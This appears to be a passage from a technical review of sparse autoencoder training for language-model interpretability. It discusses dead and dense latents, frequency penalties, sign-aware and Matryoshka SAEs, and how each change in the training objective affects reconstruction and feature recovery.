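The bias started at the geometric median in every case, so an offset probably isn't responsible for the dead latents. The death rate varies with the share of latents that can fire at once, even across the two embedding models. Competition among latents for the limited number of active places would produce this pattern, though there are only six configurations. Training also included a second loss that pulls queries towards relevant passages, and its settings could differ between rows.

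Adding AuxK at $k = 64$ cut the share of dead latents for Gemini from 29% to 0.4% but did not improve the SAE's search results. Across the two values of $k$ tested with AuxK, results on other medical datasets were worse in three of ten comparisons and about the same in the rest. AuxK trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error, which need not be what matters for search. Search quality only indirectly measures whether latents match features, but this result is a reason not to assume that revived latents are recovered concepts.

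### What happens to the surviving latents

If 70% of an SAE's 32,000 latents are dead, it has the capacity of one with 9,600. The remaining latents each have to cover more features, which creates the shortage of latents that produced mixing in the small experiments. An offset also effectively lowers L0. In the example with $\gamma = 8$, about 13 of the 64 places initially go to latents that fire on every input, which leaves 51 for the content of the input. Dead latents can therefore add to merging in two ways, although nobody seems to have measured merging directly in SAEs with many dead latents.

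The available evidence is about how well the surviving latents recover features. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, Simon and colleagues found the closest latent to each planted feature and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without it. Their standard setup has 100 latents in 50 dimensions, where random directions would score about 0.35, so the SAE without centering had learned almost nothing about the features.

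On layer 24 of ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them well:

| Latents | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Quadrupling the number of latents without centering added only 12 concepts, while centering the smallest SAE added 39. The number of live latents may not explain the whole gap. If about 75% of the 8,192 latents died without centering, as in another SAE of that size on this layer, about 2,000 survived. The smallest centered SAE had about that many latents in total, but it detected 100 concepts, while the larger uncentered SAE detected 73. One possible reason is that, with an offset, a latent's survival depends on its alignment with the mean, which is unrelated to the concepts it could represent.

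## What happens when the training objective is changed

Mean-centering prevents many dead latents without changing the loss. For dense and merged latents, researchers have instead changed the loss or the values a latent can take, and each change also tests whether the objective causes these latents. If a kind of latent disappears once the incentive for it is removed, and reconstruction barely worsens, the incentive probably caused it. The inference is weaker when the new objective penalizes the latent directly, because a strong enough penalty can remove any latent, including one that represents a real feature.

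### A penalty on firing frequency

An L0 penalty costs the same per firing however often a latent fires. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a penalty for JumpReLU SAEs that grows faster than frequency:

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens in a batch on which latent $i$ fires, and $\omega_0$ is the frequency at which the penalty per firing doubles. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the average penalty per firing is $1.01\lambda$ for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, $2\lambda$ at 10% and $6\lambda$ at 50%. Frequency therefore no longer cancels out in the trade-off between a latent's benefit and its penalty.

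Smith and colleagues considered a simpler penalty on the squared firing frequencies alone. Extra firings of a rare latent would then barely increase the penalty, so the latents' frequencies would bunch around the average. Keeping the ordinary L0 term avoids this.

With $\omega_0$ set to 0.1 or 0.01, the penalty largely eliminated dense latents in SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It barely changed the rest of the frequency histogram, particularly at $\omega_0 = 0.1$. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, but still compared favorably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

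Changing the training objective does little harm, which fits the view that dense latents are an artifact. But the harm would also be small if rarer latents now encoded the same information, so it matters whether the new latents are any better.

To measure interpretability, Smith and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict how strongly the latent fires on new text. The latent's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Researchers usually average these scores over all latents equally, which can hide an uninterpretable latent that fires often. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on 50% and scores 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, even though the low-scoring latent accounts for most of the firings. Weighting each score by firing frequency gives 0.23.

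The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. With weighting, the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. Most SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, but above a certain L0 those with the new penalty became more interpretable. The team could not explain this.

Smith and colleagues worried that the penalty might only split each dense latent into rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. The weighted score partly controls for this. If a latent that fires on 50% of tokens is split into ten that each fire on 5% and have the same low score, the weighted average doesn't change. But the average would rise if the pieces were easier to describe, such as "late in the sentence, in legal text", even if the network tracks position the same way in every kind of text and so has no such feature.

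The commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* who suggested that dense latents might span a real dense subspace also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter. One rationale for the standard sparsity penalty is description length, the amount of information needed to record the activations. By that measure, recording whether dense latents fired can take fewer bits than doing so for rare ones with the same total L0. For example, L0 is 0.5 both for one latent that fires half the time and for 500 independent latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, but recording which latents fired takes one bit per token in the first case and about 5.7 in the second.

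The team replied that ad hoc training methods often work well if the evaluation measures the right thing. The commenter agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing. These scores test whether a description predicts when a latent fires, not whether the network uses what the latent represents.

Sun and colleagues' remove-and-retrain experiment supports the commenter's objection, because it ties dense latents to a particular part of the activations. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also treats them as features. If they are, the penalty has the wrong target. Smith and colleagues left open whether researchers should remove dense latents at all. They thought some might be legitimate and others not, which would require a penalty that distinguishes between the two.

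Google later used a frequency penalty on a much larger scale in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time. The more frequent of the remaining latents were still slightly less interpretable, at least in the 1-billion-parameter model where the team measured this. The new SAEs also differ from earlier ones in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate any loss in performance caused by the penalty.

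### One latent for both signs

Antipodal pairs exist because a latent's strength can't be negative. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They modified the Gated SAE, which computes whether a latent fires and how strongly it fires in separate steps, and penalizes only the first. In their version, each latent has a learned range around zero in which it stays off. The latent adds its direction to the reconstruction when its value is above that range, and subtracts the same direction when its value is below it.

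Wieciech and colleagues found that, on synthetic data with signed features, 128 signed latents reconstructed the inputs as well as 256 ordinary ones. They then trained SAEs on the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, at three sites in each model. At an L0 of 64, SAEs with 16,384 signed latents came within about two percentage points of the variance explained by Gated SAEs with 32,768 latents. Their share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

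This seems to show that one signed latent can replace two ordinary ones, but dead latents complicate the comparison. On Pythia's MLP output, about 74% of the larger SAE's latents were dead, leaving about 8,600 live. Under 1% of the smaller, signed SAE's latents were dead, so it had nearly twice as many live ones.

A comparison at equal width isolates the effect of signs better. The table shows the sign-aware SAE minus a Gated SAE, each with 16,384 latents:

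| Model and site | Variance explained (points) | Dead latents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP output | +1.7 | −48 |
| Pythia, attention output | −0.8 | −26 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.01 | −2 |
| SmolLM3, MLP output | +1.3 | −52 |
| SmolLM3, attention output | −0.6 | −57 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.2 | +10 |

Reconstruction improved only at the two MLP sites, where the number of dead latents also fell by about half the dictionary size. On Pythia's residual stream, where both SAEs had similar numbers of live latents, signs made almost no difference. If antipodal pairs took up much of an ordinary dictionary there, signs should have helped more, although residual-stream reconstructions may already be too accurate to improve much.

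Many signed latents used both signs. Depending on the site and width, 4% to 77% fired often enough in each direction for Wieciech and colleagues to measure. But in a blinded audit, judges could rarely say how a latent's two sides were opposites. The same was true of pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions in Gated SAEs. This agrees with the theory of antipodal pairs, in which the second latent can simply mark values below the SAE's zero point.

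A signed latent might also combine two unrelated features. Suppose two features never occur together and are equally common, and the cosine similarity of their directions is $c \leq 0$. Wieciech and colleagues show that the best single direction for both leaves a share $(1+c)/2$ of their squared strength unexplained. This share is zero for exact opposites, a quarter at $c = -0.5$ and a half for features at right angles. An SAE with too few latents might merge features despite a moderate loss, so a change meant to remove redundant pairs could produce a new kind of merged latent.

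The signed latents did better than pairs of "opposite" ordinary latents in one respect. When Wieciech and colleagues intervened on the model, moving a single signed latent in opposite directions had opposite effects, whereas using a pair did not.

Allowing latents to take negative values doesn't remove density either. In GPT-2 small, the two latents for position in the text fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens. If they never fire together, a single signed latent replacing them would fire on about 75%. Allowing negative values changes how many latents represent a direction, but the dense direction is present in both cases.

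Training was also unstable. At full width on SmolLM3's residual stream, reconstruction sometimes became far worse than predicting the average activation for every token. Wieciech and colleagues held the thresholds fixed early in training, and the collapse began when the thresholds started to change. Smaller SAEs could collapse too, but no run that reset the thresholds of dead latents did. Because this instability depends on the training procedure, it is weak evidence about whether signed latents suit the network.

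### Penalizing similar directions

A composed latent overlaps with the latents for its parts, so Till proposed in *do sparse autoencoders find true features* penalizing the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions. If the network's features are close to orthogonal, the penalty should barely worsen reconstruction, and the SAE should find features it had missed because its latents were taken up by combinations.

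There is plenty of similarity between latents to penalize. One commenter found that latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small were much closer to their nearest neighbors, and even to their 100th-nearest neighbors, than random directions would be. Either composition or a network that places related features close together would produce such clusters.

Another commenter tried a similar penalty on a one-layer model, using 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 at an L0 of about 17 to 0.828 at about 18, so the shortfall from a perfect score grew by 12% even though slightly more latents were active. With the penalty, the similarities between latents clustered around 0.05 and 0.3. The lower cluster is close to a geometric limit, since 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions must have a root-mean-square similarity of at least 0.043.

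The commenter called this a "quick and dirty" experiment, and it didn't test whether composed latents had disappeared. The small loss in reconstruction is also weak evidence that the network's features are orthogonal, because a penalty can distort two correct latents and still leave a good reconstruction. If two real features are 60 degrees apart and the penalty pushes their latents to 90 degrees, each latent needs to turn by only 15 degrees. When one feature occurs alone and its latent fires, the squared error is $\sin^2 15° \approx 0.07$ for a feature of strength 1.

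Till also proposed checking whether the new SAE finds separate latents for the apparent parts of a combination, such as "the" and mathematical prose. This check would be more informative than the reconstruction score.

### Nested dictionaries

In a Matryoshka SAE, where the earliest latents must also reconstruct the input alone, the reconstruction part of the loss is a sum over groups of increasing size:

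$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents.

A small example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose a general feature $f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature $f_2$ on another 10%, each at strength 1. In an ordinary SAE, absorption avoids one firing on each joint input, which lowers the sparsity penalty by $0.1\lambda$ on average without making reconstruction worse. Now suppose the latent for $f_1$ must also reconstruct every input by itself. On joint inputs, that reconstruction has an error of 1 if the latent fires and 2 if it stays off, because it then misses both features. Absorption therefore adds 0.1 to the loss and saves only $0.1\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 1. At that level, firing a separate latent for $f_2$ wouldn't lower the loss.

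The same requirement encourages mixing, because the first group has too few latents for all the features. With a single latent and these frequencies, the best direction was 17 degrees from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. If the loss gives equal weight to a reconstruction from the first latent and one from both, the best angle satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{P_{12}}{P_1},$$

where $P_1$ is the share of inputs with $f_1$ alone and $P_{12}$ the share with both. The angle here is 9 degrees, and the second latent acquires a negative component of $f_1$ to compensate. Nesting removes the incentive for absorption in this example but leaves a milder incentive to mix.

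Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, summarize tests of Matryoshka SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B using SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. The Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduced absorption, splitting and composition, and their reconstruction was competitive. They were also best or nearly best at detecting concepts from a few latents and at removing targeted concepts.

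Merging persists, however. Martin-Linares and Ling note that latents in a Matryoshka SAE can still be redundant or composed. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption, but McDougall and colleagues list spurious composition among the open problems their release might help solve.

Nesting also conflicts with the frequency penalty, because it represents the most general features with frequent latents, which the penalty is meant to suppress as defects. If an average of 20 of the first 128 latents fire per token, their average frequency is 16%, so some of them must be dense. If none may exceed 10%, fewer than 13 can fire per token on average. The release *a bunch of matryoshka saes* used narrower inner groups than the original work specifically to make the most frequent features easier to study.

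Martin-Linares and Ling used the language model's predictions to choose which latents to keep. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they scored each latent in the smallest group by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the model's next-token loss to the latent's direction. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score, copied only those latents' encoder directions into a new SAE, froze them and trained everything else from scratch. They repeated this process for seven rounds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds. New SAEs built around these latents scored better on several SAEBench measures.

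This uses information about what affects the network's output, which an ordinary SAE never receives. But each new SAE starts with the frozen encoder directions, so a latent that survives several rounds hasn't been rediscovered independently. The main version also exempts the 197 latents from the limit on active latents. If each fired on half of all tokens, they would add almost 100 to L0, so part of the improvement could come from the extra firings.

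### Letting the SAE settle on an L0

In the 50-feature experiments, the JumpReLU SAEs whose L0 stayed near the true value of 11 used a training recipe that Anthropic published in 2025.

If a correct firing removes $m^2$ of squared error and a spurious one removes only $\epsilon^2$, the SAE will fire only for real features whenever the penalty weight $\lambda$ is between $\epsilon^2$ and $m^2$. With $m = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the plateau runs from $\lambda = 0.01$ to $\lambda = 1$.

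The plateau disappears if features are often faint. Suppose their strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Firing a latent then lowers the loss only if its feature's strength exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so latents fire on 90% of their features' appearances at $\lambda = 0.01$ and on 68% at $\lambda = 0.1$. With a true L0 of 11, the SAE's L0 would drop from 9.9 to 7.5 over that range. A plateau in a real network would be useful evidence about the right L0.

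McDougall and colleagues considered a penalty that gives up this freedom in return for control, and trained their released SAEs with it. It replaces the usual L0 term with

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\,(L_0 - L_0^*)^2,$$

where $L_0^*$ is the L0 they want. The penalty pulls L0 up or down towards the target, whether or not the target suits the network. Their targets for single-layer SAEs ranged from 10 to 150.

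Composition lowers the training loss when $\lambda$ exceeds the variance of the features' strengths, so a value of $\lambda$ near the low end of a plateau is less likely to cause it than one near the high end, although both give the same L0.

### When a penalty hides a real feature

SynthSAEBench contains a planted feature that occurs on 40% of inputs, so a latent that represents it correctly has to be dense. For a feature this common with strength 1, one can calculate how the frequency penalty ranks different ways of representing it. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the losses are:

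| Representation | L0 penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent that fires whenever the feature occurs | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| One latent that fires on half of the occurrences | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Two latents that each cover half of the occurrences | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The ordinary penalty is the same for the correct latent and the split pair. Under the frequency penalty, the correct latent has the highest loss of the three. The split pair reconstructs the feature perfectly, and no latent fires on more than 20% of inputs, so neither the reconstruction error nor the frequency histogram would reveal the problem. An SAE might not find this solution, because some other difference between inputs would have to determine which of the two latents fires. Training with the frequency penalty on SynthSAEBench would show whether it does.

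To check what happens to a known dense signal in a language model, such as position in the sentence, researchers could train one linear classifier to read it from the SAE's reconstruction and another to read it from the original activations. Smith and colleagues made this comparison for harmful intent in user prompts. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on prompts like those in the training data, but on unfamiliar prompts the reconstruction classifier scored about 0.05 lower. If a frequency penalty made position harder to read from the reconstruction, the SAE would have discarded part of a real signal. If position remained just as readable but no single latent tracked it, the penalty would have spread the signal over several latents.
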